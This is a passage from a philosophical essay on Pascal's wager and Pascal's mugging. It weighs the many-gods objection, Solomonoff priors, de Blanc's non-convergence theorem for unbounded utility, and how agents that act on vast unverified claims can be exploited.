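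The existence of Christians is evidence for the Christian God over the hidden god, however. Suppose you start out thinking the two gods are equally probable, and then consider that the world contains a New Testament and people who testify to it. Say the probability of this is 90% if the Christian God exists and 30% if the hidden god exists, since people invent religions anyway. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, the Christian God is now three times as probable as the hidden god. These numbers are made up, but a much smaller difference would be enough for the wager.

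The sceptic could reply that the hidden god plants false religions as part of the test, which would raise the 30% to 90% and make the two gods equally probable again. But a god who hides and plants false religions is less probable to begin with than a god who hides, because the first has to meet an extra condition. Hiding also doesn't suggest that a god prefers sceptics. Pascal thought that God hides from people who don't seek him, and a god could just as well hide to reward those who believe without proof.

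Testimony can therefore favour the Christian God over an invented rival. To tell whether it favours Christianity or Islam, you would have to compare their scriptures and reported miracles. That is a historical question, and the fact that each religion has witnesses doesn't settle it.

### Simplicity

William Lycan and George Schlesinger compared the choice between gods to a common problem in science, where several theories fit the same observations and scientists prefer the simplest. They argued that a perfect being is the simplest god, because calling a god perfect already specifies how powerful, wise and good he is. A god with limited power would need a further explanation for why his power stops where it does.

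Simplicity does seem to count against a god who saves people for stepping on exactly one pavement crack. It doesn't favour Christianity over Islam, because both religions worship a perfect being, and Muslims would add that one God is simpler than a Trinity. The anti-Christian god can be perfect too, since being perfect doesn't settle whom a god saves. If a perfect being would reward people who follow the evidence, the simplest god may be one who prefers sceptics.

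In *Betting on God*, Armour-Garb (1999) argues that appealing to simplicity doesn't solve the problem. He still thinks the wager gives a reason to believe in some god, even if it can't select one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this overlooks the "Professor's God", who rewards people for humbly staying sceptical and punishes those who adopt theism out of self-interest.

Schlesinger also appealed to the principle of sufficient reason, which holds that everything has an explanation. In the form he needs, the principle leads to theism, so most people who accept it are already theists and have little need for the wager, and it doesn't help agnostics who reject it.

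### What a good god would reward

If the candidate gods are all perfect, we can next compare their conduct. Craig Duncan uses this comparison to rebuild the many-gods objection in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* (2018). He first rejects what he calls the ambitious version, on which any positive probability for a god who favours sceptics defeats the wager, because the reward is infinite.

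Duncan instead gives salvation an arbitrarily large finite value, so a higher chance of salvation is worth more than a lower one. The ambitious objection then fails, because it requires a very improbable god to count as much as a more probable one.

In the chapter, subtitled "A Defeat, Then a Resurrection", Duncan resurrects a modest version of the objection. The unbeliever claims only that nobody can show the Christian God to be more probable than the god who favours sceptics, not that any probability will do. Duncan's version of that god saves people who believe in no god and annihilates everyone else, including Muslims.

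Duncan concedes that scripture favours the Christian God, since the sceptics' god has none. But he thinks this evidence is extremely weak, because the gospels contradict one another in places and people who were not eyewitnesses wrote them decades after the events.

He puts a moral argument on the other side. The Christian God of the wager saves only Christians, and Duncan thinks a morally perfect being would not exclude people for an innocent belief. Philip Quinn had defended such a god by arguing that nobody deserves infinite happiness, so salvation is a gift, and a person who doesn't receive a gift has no complaint. Duncan answers with the example of a teacher who hands out Halloween sweets to everyone except a child with red hair. The teacher acts wrongly even though none of the children deserved sweets.

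This argument also applies to the god who favours sceptics, and Duncan accepts that it makes both gods very improbable, at "a small fraction of 1% at most", but he doesn't reduce either probability to zero. If a perfect being cannot exclude anyone, the true probability is zero, but people can reasonably be unsure of a moral argument, just as mathematicians can be unsure of an unproved theorem.

Duncan then argues that the sceptics' god, who saves unbelievers, behaves slightly less badly than a god who saves converts. Pascal addressed people who lack sufficient evidence for God, so those who remain unbelievers respect the evidence and those who convert go beyond it. The sceptics' god at least rewards a kind of virtue, whereas the other god withholds the evidence and then saves only people who ignore its absence.

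Scripture thus favours one god and morality the other, and Duncan doubts that anyone can weigh the two precisely enough to detect a difference of, say, 0.001%. Suppose you think scripture multiplies the odds in favour of the Christian God by something between 1 and 10, and the moral argument divides them by something in the same range. If the odds began even, they could now be anywhere from 10 to 1 in his favour to 10 to 1 against. This imprecise credence protects the unbeliever from the wager, which exact equality would not.

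The low probabilities matter less to Duncan's argument than he suggests. If heaven is worth a trillion times what a person gives up for religion, a difference of 0.001% between the gods' probabilities makes belief better by about 20 million times what the person gives up. His argument needs the evidence to be hard to weigh, and it would work as well if each god had a probability of 10%. It also depends on his low opinion of the New Testament, which he states but does not defend at length. A reader who finds its testimony moderately good could decide that it outweighs a debatable argument about which unfair god is less unfair.

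The strongest part of his case may be his argument that two of the wager's assumptions conflict, namely that the evidence is insufficient and that God excludes unbelievers. He quotes the Christian philosopher William Lane Craig, who says that nobody rejects Christ for lack of evidence, and that those who reject him love "darkness rather than light". If Craig is right, it is easier to see why God would exclude unbelievers, but then the evidence is sufficient and nobody needs the wager. If the evidence is insufficient, excluding people who disbelieve for that reason looks unjust.

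One response to the moral argument is to suppose that God is morally imperfect. Duncan replies that the argument would not apply to an imperfect god who favours Christians, but that scripture would no longer support belief in him, since Christians worship a perfect God. This reply overlooks the possibility that a flawed god inspired scriptures that call him perfect.

The moral argument doesn't favor either Christianity or Islam over the other. A god who saves only Muslims excludes people for innocent beliefs, just as a god who saves only Christians does. A Christian or Muslim God who saved all decent people would escape this criticism, but nobody would have a reason to wager on him, since he would save decent unbelievers too.

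### Smilansky's case for a secular life

Smilansky (2022), in *Reversing Pascal*, offers another reason to think a good god might prefer unbelievers. He starts by observing that many people say they believe an all-knowing God will severely punish adultery, theft and serious lying, yet they do these things repeatedly. The same people take care to hide an affair from their spouses, and drivers slow down when they see a police car. They can control themselves when they expect another person to catch them, so Smilansky thinks weakness of will and irrationality explain too little of their wrongdoing. He concludes that many of these people don't really believe in God, or believe only weakly.

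If so, their prayers and the religious education they give their children are largely pretence. A secular adulterer deceives his wife, but a supposedly religious one also deceives everyone about what he believes and who he is. A God who cares deeply about morality would probably punish the supposedly religious man more. Someone who thinks there is a real chance he will seriously misbehave should therefore bet on a secular life.

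Lebens and Statman (2023), in *Religion, hypocrisy, and betting on secularity*, reply that the God of the established religions cares about worship as well as morality. They also think Smilansky's argument works only if hypocrisy is bad enough to outweigh almost everything else. If it were that bad, the safest life would be an openly selfish one, because a person who professes no standards can't be a hypocrite. And someone who became secular only to please God would be a hypocrite too.

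They also dispute the puzzle, saying that religious people often have faith, which allows for more doubt than belief does, and that divine punishment seems remote. A first-century rabbi, Yochanan ben Zakkai, told his students on his deathbed that he hoped they would fear God as much as they feared other people. The students were surprised that he asked for so little, and he replied that people who commit a crime hope only that nobody will see them.

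An anonymous reviewer suggested a comparison with college rules to Lebens and Statman. Students who have read the rules are punished more harshly for breaking them but may break them less often. If God punishes religious offenders twice as severely as secular ones, a religious life is safer only if it cuts the chance of serious wrongdoing by more than half. Smilansky doubts that religion has that large an effect. He points out that Japan and the Scandinavian countries have little religion and little crime, but such countries differ in many other ways, and he calls the research on religion and delinquency inconclusive. He accepts that religious people report somewhat less infidelity, but the evidence doesn't show which life would be safer.

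Smilansky's God differs from the anti-Christian god because he punishes hypocrites but not sincere Christians. Smilansky also assumes that God doesn't send people to hell merely for unbelief, which removes the threat that gives the wager much of its force. His argument applies equally to hypocritical Muslims and hypocritical Christians, so it gives no reason to think either religion more probable than the other.

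### Credences that change through deliberation

Paul Bartha's updating rule would let credences become unequal without any new evidence. His *Pascal's Wager and the Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (2018) starts from Pascal's advice to act in ways that promote belief. People who follow it but still have some doubt face the wager again with a higher credence, and this should continue until their credences settle. He adapts the idea from a model in which groups in a population compete to survive. According to *Infinity in Pascal's Wager*, he conjectures that if the wager can meet the other objections, the many-gods objection adds no further threat.

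To apply the rule to the anti-Christian god, suppose you have a credence of 1% in the Christian God, 0.1% in the anti-Christian god and 98.9% in no god. Wagering on the Christian God has an expected score of 0.01. Wagering on either of the others scores 0.001, because it saves you only if the anti-Christian god exists. Your credence in the Christian God rises from 1% to 9% after one round of updating, and to 91% after two. If you instead start with 0.1% in the Christian God and 1% in the anti-Christian god, your credence in the Christian God falls to 0.01% after one round, and your credence in no god stays at about 99%.

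If both gods start at 1%, Bartha's rule leaves their credences unchanged. He would reject these credences as unstable, but his rule gives no reason to favor either god. Between Christianity and Islam, too, whichever starts with more credence ends with all of it. The rule magnifies any initial difference, so that difference still has to be justified some other way.

### What a believer, an agnostic and an atheist could conclude

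A Christian who finds the testimony for her religion convincing can reasonably think that her God is more probable than the anti-Christian god. She then has a prudential reason to practise her religion as well as an evidential one. A Muslim who finds the Quran convincing can reason the same way, but neither's reasoning should persuade the other. Mougin and Sober (1994), in *Betting against Pascal's Wager*, say that the only strong traditional objection to Pascal is that he assumes a particular theology without justification. The wager can't supply that justification, so it has to come from the believer's evidence for her theology.

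An agnostic could follow Franklin, who thinks a present-day reader should respond to the wager by investigating. He draws on the economist John Maynard Keynes's idea that a probability can rest on more or less evidence. When it rests on very little, a small amount of further evidence is likely to change it, so inquiry that takes little effort is worthwhile. Franklin compares this to an animal deciding whether to commit itself to one feeding ground or keep exploring. The advice is sensible, but it is hard to say when the agnostic may stop investigating. With stakes this large, another hour of reading could always shift her credences enough to change the answer, and Pascal would object that she is living as an unbeliever in the meantime.

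An atheist can decline the wager if she thinks the considerations on each side are too hard to weigh for her to judge either god more probable. She should avoid saying that the two gods are equally probable, because she has no evidence for such an exact claim, and the smallest argument for Christianity would then make the Christian God more probable. Many atheists would probably admit that the Christian God is at least slightly more probable than a god philosophers invented to make a point. If the stakes are equal and large enough, an atheist who admits this can't use the anti-Christian god to escape the wager. To escape it, she would have to reject the rule that a tiny probability of an enormous reward can outweigh everything else.

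## Pascal's mugging: the same problem with finite payoffs

Standard decision theory has no infinite utilities, and some of the wager's strangest results, such as a hamburger worth as much as a religious life, come from doing arithmetic with ∞. But *Pascal's mugging* suggests that the rule of maximising expected utility wouldn't be safe even if every payoff had to be finite. The name refers to a demand for something small, along with an unsupported claim that a vast but finite good or harm depends on it.

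### Five dollars or 3↑↑↑↑3 lives

The case comes from a blog post by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger asks you for five dollars. If you refuse, he says, he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. (The Matrix is the simulated world in the film of that name, so he is claiming that our universe is a computer simulation and that he has powers in the world that runs it.)

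The arrows are a notation for very large numbers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth devised. One arrow means raising to a power, and each additional arrow means repeating the previous operation:

3↑3 = 3³ = 27

3↑↑3 = 3↑(3↑3) = 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987

3↑↑↑3 = 3↑↑(3↑↑3) = a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below

A tower of only four threes has about 3.6 trillion digits, and a tower of five has more digits than there are atoms in the known universe. The stranger's number belongs to a sequence that starts with 3, in which each number is the height of the next tower of threes. The second number is 3↑↑3 and the third is 3↑↑↑3. The number of people he threatens to kill is the one at position 3↑↑↑3.

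You would presumably give his story a very low credence. Yudkowsky suggests a decimal point, then enough zeros to fill a Bible, then a 1. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that fraction still gives, for all practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3. The expected number of deaths from refusing is therefore enormous, and if lives count equally, you should pay.

Yudkowsky did not think anyone should pay. He said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality, and he offered the case as an unsolved problem for people who might design an AI. Although a person would laugh at the stranger, a program that chose only by calculating expected utilities would have no other way to overrule the result.

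Some readers of the post objected that so many people could never fit into the part of the universe we can affect. But the stranger claims to act from outside our universe, and you can't be certain that the physics there is the same as ours. Others suggested counting any number of identical lives as one, since there can't be 3↑↑↑↑3 distinct human beings. Other readers replied that the stranger could threaten 3↑↑↑↑3 units of lost utility, by whatever measure you use, without mentioning people.

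### Bostrom's dialogue

In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), the mugger promises a reward. He stops Pascal in a dark alley but has forgotten his gun, so he offers to come back tomorrow with twice the contents of Pascal's wallet if Pascal hands it over now. He then raises the offer to ten times. Pascal thinks there is 1 chance in 1,000 that he would keep such a promise, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents. Pascal sensibly replies that the larger promise is less believable, because the wallet holds 10 livres and he doubts that the man has 20,000.

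The mugger now says he has magical powers and can deliver any finite amount of happiness he promises. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has these powers and would use them to keep any promise he made that night. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, who values every happy day equally and sets no limit on their total value. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days.

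Hand over the wallet: (10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸) − 1 = 99 happy days

Keep the wallet: 0

Pascal can't find a mistake in the mathematics. He says he has begun to have doubts about infinite values, but the mugger assures him that the offer involves none, and Pascal hands over his wallet.

His mistake may have been to assign the same probability to every promise, however large, after saying that large promises are less believable. Peter Baumann objected to this in the same year, calling it "extremely implausible" that the probability should be independent of the amount, according to *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay on gwern.net. The essay adds that nobody could calculate the probability that the mugger's next statement will be true, since he might say something whose truth no procedure can determine.

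Suppose Pascal's credence falls as the promise grows. If a promise ten times as large is a tenth as believable, its expected value is the same, and the mugger gains nothing by raising the offer. If it is a fifth as believable, its expected value doubles, and he will eventually get the wallet if he keeps raising the offer. Baumann's objection therefore works only if Pascal's credence falls at least as fast as the promised reward grows.

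### Solomonoff's prior

A *prior* is the credence you give a hypothesis before you see the evidence. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a way of setting priors that makes precise the old advice to prefer simple explanations. For each hypothesis, you find the shortest computer program that expresses it. If that program is *n* bits long, the prior is roughly 2⁻ⁿ, so each additional bit halves the prior.

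This works against the mugger for most numbers he could name. A program that specifies an arbitrary number has to contain its digits. An arbitrary hundred-digit number takes about 330 bits, which reduces the prior by a factor about as large as the number itself, so a threat to kill that many people would have roughly the same expected death toll as a threat to kill a few.

But a very short program can calculate 3↑↑↑↑3. Suppose the stranger's story takes 1,000 bits without the number, and the number takes another 200. The story's prior probability is then 2⁻¹²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁶¹. These lengths are invented, but the expected number of deaths would still be astronomical if the story took a million bits. If a fifth arrow adds ten bits to the program, the story becomes 1,024 times less probable, but the number of victims grows by a vastly larger factor.

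Solomonoff's prior depends on the length of a program, not on how much time or memory the program uses. Yudkowsky considered penalising time and memory too, but noted that the galaxies would take much less computing if they were tiny lights on a painted backdrop. The penalty would therefore make the backdrop more probable relative to real galaxies, and the saving in computation doesn't seem a good reason to believe in it.

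You could instead assign the stranger's story a probability of 1 in 3↑↑↑↑3 or less. Yudkowsky's later post *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) explains what is wrong with this, using a stranger who offers to save only 10^(10¹⁰⁰) lives for five dollars. If your credence in his offer is 1 in 10^(10¹⁰⁰), you would need about 3 × 10¹⁰⁰ independent observations, each twice as likely if he is honest, to reach even odds that he is telling the truth. That is far more than the number of atoms in the known universe, which is about 10⁸⁰. Even if he snapped his fingers and made a giant silhouette appear, you would still have to think he was lying.

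### De Blanc's theorem

Peter de Blanc, who had discussed a variant of the problem with Yudkowsky in 2006, proved that an agent of this kind has a more general difficulty. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, models the world as an unknown function. The agent puts in a whole number and gets a whole number back, and so far it has tried only finitely many inputs. The theorem has three conditions:

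1. The agent gives a positive credence to every computable function that fits the results so far. (A function is computable if some program can work out its value for every input.)
2. These credences don't shrink too fast. A computable function gives a positive lower limit for each of them, as happens with Solomonoff's prior.
3. The agent's utility has no bound, and its absolute size never falls below some computable function that also has no bound. Every computable utility function without a bound meets this condition.

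Under these conditions, the expected utility of any untried input does not converge. As the agent sums credence times utility over more and more hypotheses, the total never settles on a finite number.

The proof uses a relative of the *Busy Beaver* numbers, which are the largest outputs that short programs can produce. If all programs are put in a numbered list, *B*(*n*) is the largest output that any of the first *n* gives for the input in question. *B* grows so fast that it exceeds every computable function infinitely often. De Blanc uses the programs that produce these largest outputs to construct hypotheses that fit the agent's past observations and have utilities at least as large, in absolute size, as *B*(*n*). The credences in these hypotheses can't shrink as fast as *B* grows, because they have a computable lower bound. So for infinitely many hypotheses, credence times utility has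 an absolute size of at least 1. The terms of a convergent series have to approach zero, so the sum of these products can't converge.

A much simpler series shows what this would mean for someone making a choice.

| Hypothesis | Credence | Payoff | Credence × payoff | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 1/4 | −16 | −4 | −2 |
| Third | 1/8 | 64 | 8 | 6 |
| Fourth | 1/16 | −256 | −16 | −10 |

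You should take the bet if you stop after the third hypothesis, refuse it if you stop after the fourth, and take it if you stop after the fifth. You have no good reason to stop at any particular point, and this problem affects every decision, including whether to buy groceries. The mugger's speech adds one more hypothesis to consider. A real agent can consider only a limited number of hypotheses, so it will reach some answer, but the most extreme hypothesis it happened to include may determine that answer.

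De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to an agent that acts repeatedly and has to choose a general plan. If its utility has no upper limit (in a suitably computable sense), the expected utility of every plan is either undefined or +∞, even though every payoff is finite. If its utility has no lower limit either, every expected utility is undefined.

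The theorem covers fewer cases than the story of the stranger suggests. In the 2009 version, utility depends only on what the agent perceives, as if people cared about their perceptions of their families and not about the families themselves. De Blanc calls this perhaps his most questionable assumption philosophically. Bostrom's Pascal fits it fairly well, because he would live through the happy days. But the people the stranger threatens to kill would die where you could never see them, so the theorem doesn't cover someone who cares about them. De Blanc thinks it may be possible to extend the argument, but he didn't prove that. An agent could also avoid the result by considering fewer hypotheses, or by having a utility function that no program can approximate. He says the simplest way to avoid it may be to bound utility, which has problems of its own.

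An agent can also lack a best plan for a different reason. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines utility functions for AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses a prior like Solomonoff's. In one example, the agent should eventually take a certain action, but it always does better by waiting one more step. The paper requires the utility function to be continuous for a best plan to exist, and the one in this example is not.

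### Whether the mugger's words are evidence

Readers of Yudkowsky's post soon argued that paying the stranger might be as likely to cause the deaths as to prevent them, much as critics of the wager argue with rival gods. One reader pointed out that typing "QWERTYUIOP" might, for all we know, lead to enormous suffering in a world outside ours. It might equally prevent suffering, and nobody hesitates to type it.

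Let *N* be the number of people at risk and *c* the value of five dollars to you, measured in lives. Let *p* be your credence that they will die only if you refuse, and *q* your credence that they will die only if you pay. Paying has the higher expected utility when

*p* − *q* > *c* / *N*

This is almost the same condition as for the Christian and anti-Christian gods with finite stakes. With *N* equal to 3↑↑↑↑3, any difference in the stranger's favour that you could write in ordinary decimals would satisfy it. Yudkowsky thought that infinite payoffs made it easy to argue that rival gods cancel out. (He gave that argument too much credit, since ∞ − ∞ is undefined.) With finite payoffs, he said, any tiny difference left between the probabilities would dominate the decision.

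One reader gave a reason to expect *p* and *q* to differ. The stranger said he would kill the people if you refused, and people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Suppose *p* and *q* are equal before he speaks, and that a being who meant the threat would be 1% more likely to make this speech than a being who planned the reverse. Then *p* becomes 1.01 times *q*. Even if *q* is only 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the difference is 10⁻¹⁰⁰², far more than the formula requires.

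Other readers answered that what we know about people may not apply to the mugger. If he is telling the truth, he is not a person in the usual sense, and he might be threatening people just to test you. If he is lying, he is someone who began the conversation with an outrageous lie to get money. Others replied that he would still be a thinking being, and that thinking beings probably mean what they say slightly more often than they mean the opposite.

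The last reply is hard to assess, because we have no data on beings from outside the universe. But even if the man's words are no evidence of what he will do, it doesn't follow that *p* equals *q*. As with the gods, missing evidence is different from balanced evidence. You might think an honest being was anywhere from half to twice as likely as a perverse one to make the speech. Paying could then be enormously better or enormously worse than refusing, and under the permissive rule for imprecise credences you may keep your money. This defence is limited, because his words would be evidence if he had already made several smaller threats and always carried them out exactly as he said.

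His words could also count against him. In a footnote to *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, Hiller and Hasan (2023) argue that someone who could hand out quadrillions of happy days would be unlikely to ask for a wallet. By Bayes' theorem, asking for it is evidence that he lacks the powers he claims. That seems right, but Bostrom's mugger can compensate by promising more days. If an all-powerful being is a thousand times less likely than a trickster to ask for a wallet, Pascal's credence falls from about 1 in 10 quadrillion to 1 in 10 quintillion, and promising a thousand times as many days offsets the drop.

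The footnote also doesn't settle what the mugger would do if he had the powers. His request makes it less likely that he is an all-powerful being who rewards people for paying, but also less likely that he is one who rewards them for refusing. Pascal might conclude that unknown beings elsewhere are more likely than the mugger to reward him, and that they would prefer him to keep his wallet. The calculation would then favour keeping it, but only because of a different remote possibility.

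### The version without a mugger

The problem can arise without anyone making a threat. A reader of the 2007 post observed that "you can pascal-mug yourself" by wondering whether one of your choices determines the fate of 3↑↑↑↑3 people. A commenter called Kindly gave a fuller version in response to Pentashagon's *Strongmanning Pascal's Mugging* (2013). Before Kindly had written anything, you could have hypothesized that sending Kindly five dollars would save 3↑↑↑3 people from torture and get them candy instead. You can invent endless hypotheses like this, and Kindly asked how anyone could show that the expected benefit is always small enough to ignore.

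Yudkowsky replied that this was "the real core" of the problem, and that he was surprised Bostrom had left it out. It no longer matters whether a mugger's words are evidence, or whether refusing would discourage other muggers. But it is less clear that a particular stranger would get your five dollars, because everything else you could do with the money also has a tiny chance of some vast effect. An agent that calculated everything would pursue whichever possibility had the largest product of credence and payoff.

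The reply that opposite hypotheses cancel seems more plausible here, because no one has told you which to believe. One reader of the first post argued that typing QWERTYUIOP to save people and typing it to kill them are equally complex hypotheses with the same evidence, so they must be equally probable. The two differ by only one word in English, but that doesn't guarantee that their shortest programs have the same length, and under Solomonoff's prior a one-bit difference makes one hypothesis twice as probable as the other. Yudkowsky added, in a comment under Pentashagon's post, that the balance would also have to stay exact after every bit of evidence you see for the rest of your life. He thought it very unlikely that the world, or anyone's values, would be arranged so conveniently.

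### Asking for the largest reward

Hiller and Hasan's sequel in the philosophy journal *Dialogue* returns to the point where Bostrom's Pascal agreed to give one probability for any promise. This time, Pascal asks the mugger to name the largest reward he can deliver. The mugger says that he can deliver only finite amounts, but that there is no limit to how large they can be. Pascal then refuses to name any odds in advance, because the mugger, who names his reward second, could always choose one large enough to outweigh them.

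This is a good answer to Bostrom's mugger, who needs to know Pascal's odds before naming a reward. It doesn't help against Yudkowsky's stranger, who states his number at the start. A cleverer mugger could also answer the question by saying that his limit was 3↑↑↑↑3 happy days. Pascal would then have a definite reward to consider, and Solomonoff's prior would not make Pascal's credence low enough to refuse it.

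Hiller and Hasan don't rest their case on this reply, and they let the mugger try again. Pascal agrees to give a formula for his credence that the mugger could deliver *x* days of bliss:

1 / (10⁶ × (*x* + 1,000))

However large *x* is, the expected value of the promise stays below a millionth of a day. Pascal also guesses that the chance of the mugger promising exactly *x* days is 1/2ˣ. Then the mugger's Boss arrives. She says that whenever he would promise *x* days, 2ˣ of his colleagues silently promise the same. The 2ˣ promises offset the 1/2ˣ chance, so each possible value of *x* now contributes

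*x* / (10⁶ × (*x* + 1,000))

days to the expected value. As *x* grows this approaches a millionth of a day, and infinitely many contributions of that size add up to more than any finite number. Pascal thinks the story about the colleagues is crazy and divides everything by 1,000 quadrillion, but the sum still has no limit.

Pascal switches to a steeper formula. The mugger asks what justifies it apart from Pascal's wish to keep his wallet, and Pascal has no answer. De Blanc's proof makes Pascal's position look worse, because it shows that no computable formula falls fast enough to offset every reward a program can describe.

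A stranger then gives Pascal what Hiller and Hasan call the "many muggers" reply. One of the mugger's friends might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days for turning the offer down. Pascal overlooked this possibility only because the mugger had drawn his attention to the rewards for paying. The stranger says that for each remote reward Pascal might get by paying, there is an equally probable reward of the same size for refusing, so he can ignore both.

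Under this reply, Pascal should still take some small probabilities into account. Driving his car slightly changes the chance of climate damage, and is more likely to raise it than lower it, so he should count that effect. He should also step back from the mugger, because that lowers his chance of being knocked out. Hiller and Hasan can therefore refuse the mugger without giving up ordinary precautions, which is an attractive feature of their proposal.

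Its weak point is the claim that the remote rewards match. The stranger concedes that some may be objectively more likely than others, but says Pascal has no reason to assign a greater total to either side. This again treats a lack of evidence as balanced evidence. If Pascal can't compare the totals, he may be allowed to keep his wallet, but he hasn't calculated that paying is worth nothing.

Matching the possibilities one to one doesn't help either when there are infinitely many of them. Suppose there is an endless list of rewards for paying and another for refusing, and each reward is worth one happy day in expectation. You can pair the first reward on each list, then the second, and so on, with nothing left over. But you can also pair the first reward for paying with the second for refusing, the second with the third, and so on, which leaves the first reward for refusing unmatched. Pairing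 can't show that the totals are equal, because neither list has a finite total.

Pascal should ask what else might happen if he kept his wallet. But the stranger's question raises many more remote possibilities, even without a mugger to suggest them, and Pascal still has no way to add them up.

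## Why a policy of acting on vast claims invites exploitation

Even if Pascal could add up every remote possibility, and the total favoured paying, he would have another problem. Once people heard that he had given his wallet to a man who promised him happy days, others would come with promises of their own. The exploitation objection generalises this worry, and it has four premises:

1. It costs almost nothing to claim that a vast payoff depends on someone's choice.
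2. An agent who acts on such claims without checking them rewards people for making them.
3. People make a claim more often when it pays.
4. When two unchecked claims conflict, the agent acts on the one with the larger number, unless it is much less believable.

The agent will therefore hear more and more of these claims, and will end up serving whoever names the largest number.

A reader who commented under *Pascal's Mugging* gave an example of how easy it is to make an effective threat. Two muggers each demand $10. One has a homemade single-shot pistol, and the other seems to be unarmed. You suggest that the first man shoot the second and split the money with you. He refuses because the unarmed man claims to have a sniper friend who is probably watching, though the man with the pistol has never met this sniper. With one sentence, the unarmed man has earned as much as he would with a gun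 and protected himself from a real one. The reader concluded that taking minuscule chances so seriously "means anyone can yank my chain" with a few big numbers, and that once word got around, "the world will no longer contain acceptable outcomes".

The third premise holds only if other people find out how the agent behaves. Secrecy gives only limited protection, because the mugger knows that Pascal paid and can come back the next night.

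Ordinary fraud supports the first three premises fairly well. The philosopher Neil Levy (2025), in *Betting on Scams*, notes that fraudsters can send huge numbers of emails for almost nothing but have limited time for the people who answer. A wildly implausible story can help them, because it puts off anyone who would back out later. They wouldn't even need this filter with an agent known for acting on improbable promises.

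Levy, however, doesn't think most victims calculate as Bostrom's Pascal does. He discusses a woman, Eve, whose online admirer said he had found gold bars in South Sudan and needed £5,000 to ship them to England. She didn't send the £5,000, but she repeatedly sent smaller amounts, including £1,200 towards his supposed journey to join her. Levy suggests that many such victims think the story is probably false and bet on it anyway. Long odds and a large prize can't fully explain this, because people who buy lottery tickets rarely stake thousands of pounds on them. He thinks sending the money also lets victims enjoy the thought that the story is already true. This account is speculative, though he proposes an experiment to test it. An expected-utility maximiser would be an easier target than Eve, since a fraudster could always get more money from the maximiser by promising a larger reward.

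### What lying does to the expected payoff

Suppose that a stranger asks you for $5 and promises a benefit worth 10¹⁵ dollars to you. You think that one such claimant in 10⁹ is honest. The expected value of paying is

(10⁻⁹ × 10¹⁵) − 5 = 999,995

You should pay, and you should still pay if he asks for $900,000. The table shows what happens as word gets around.

| | Honest claimants | Claimed payoff | Expected payoff |
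|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1 in 10⁹ | 10¹⁵ | $1,000,000 |
| After liars become a thousand times as common | 1 in 10¹² | 10¹⁵ | $1,000 |
| After the liars add three zeros | 1 in 10¹² | 10¹⁸ | $1,000,000 |

The last row assumes that a claim of 10¹⁸ is as believable as a claim of 10¹⁵. Baumann would object that larger promises are less believable, but the incentive to lie can lower credibility only so far, because the number of possible liars is limited. If ten billion people each made one claim a second for a century, they would make about 3 × 10¹⁹ claims. If one of those claims were honest, a promise of 10²¹ dollars would still be worth more than $30 in expectation, and a liar could easily promise ten times as much. Any further fall in credibility would have to come from the improbability of the claimed powers.

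Paying a claimant can also have the same expected value in two importantly different situations. If one claimant in every billion is honest, an agent rich enough to pay a billion of them would spend $5 billion and receive 10¹⁵ dollars, a huge profit even though 999,999,999 of them were lying. An agent with only $1,000 could pay 200 claimants, and would have one chance in five million of reaching the honest one. But your credence of one in a billion might instead mean that there is a one-in-a-billion chance that anybody has such powers at all. In that case you could pay every claimant on Earth and would almost certainly get nothing, because repeating the payment doesn't make success any more likely. The stranger with powers from outside the Matrix seems to be a case of this second kind.

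A second mugger, B, then says he will do you harm worth 10¹⁶ dollars if you pay the first mugger, A. You give B's threat a credence of 10⁻⁹ too.

Pay A: 10⁶ − 10⁷ − 5 = −9,000,005

Refuse A: 0

You should now refuse. But if A raises his promise to 10¹⁷, paying is worth 10⁸ − 10⁷ − 5, or almost $90 million, so you should pay, until B raises his threat again. Neither man has given any evidence, and your choice depends on who spoke last. B could also offer to withdraw his threat for a fee, so the two could work together to keep taking your money.

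If two muggers, A and B, both promise you $10¹⁵ and A seems 1% more likely to be honest than B, paying A is worth $9,995. Muggers would therefore have a reason to make themselves seem more honest, for example by dressing well.

### Claims that spread without an exploiter

A claim about enormous stakes can spread even if nobody sets out to profit from it. In *Memes*, a chapter of *The Selfish Gene*, the biologist Richard Dawkins (1976) coined the word *meme* for an idea that people copy from one another, and that can spread whether or not it is true or useful. One of his examples is the threat of hellfire, which has been very effective at making people follow religious rules. Dawkins doubts that priests were clever enough to have invented it for that purpose. He thinks the idea lasted because of its deep psychological effect, and that it and the belief in God helped each other to spread. Religious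 communities also praised faith without evidence, which discouraged people from checking whether these ideas were true.

Some texts use the same method more openly. Susan Blackmore (1997), writing in *The Skeptic*, describes examples that readers sent to the columnist Douglas Hofstadter. The simplest was the instruction "Copy me!", and others added a promise of three wishes or the threat of a curse. Chain letters also work this way.

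Suppose that a chain letter asks everyone who receives it to send out ten copies. If 5% of people comply, each letter leads to half a letter on average, and the chain soon dies out. If adding a threat raises compliance to 20%, each letter leads to two more, and after 20 rounds there are about a million, even if the threat is false and four readers in five ignore it. People who multiply credence by payoff would all comply with any letter that threatened a large enough loss. If recipients sometimes changed the size of the loss when they copied the letter, the versions with larger losses would spread best among these people, without anyone intending it.

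The most detailed historical case is the European witch-hunts, in which people killed tens of thousands of supposed witches between about 1430 and 1750. Hofhuis and Boudry (2019), in *'Viral' Hunts?*, describe how several beliefs combined to keep the hunts going. Courts believed witchcraft was secret and exceptionally dangerous, so they suspended their normal limits on torture, which were safeguards that might have exposed the alleged threat as false. Torture produced confessions, and because witches supposedly met at gatherings called sabbats, interrogators demanded the names of others who had been there. Witches could also supposedly fly, so their accomplices might live far away, and one trial could lead to others in distant towns.

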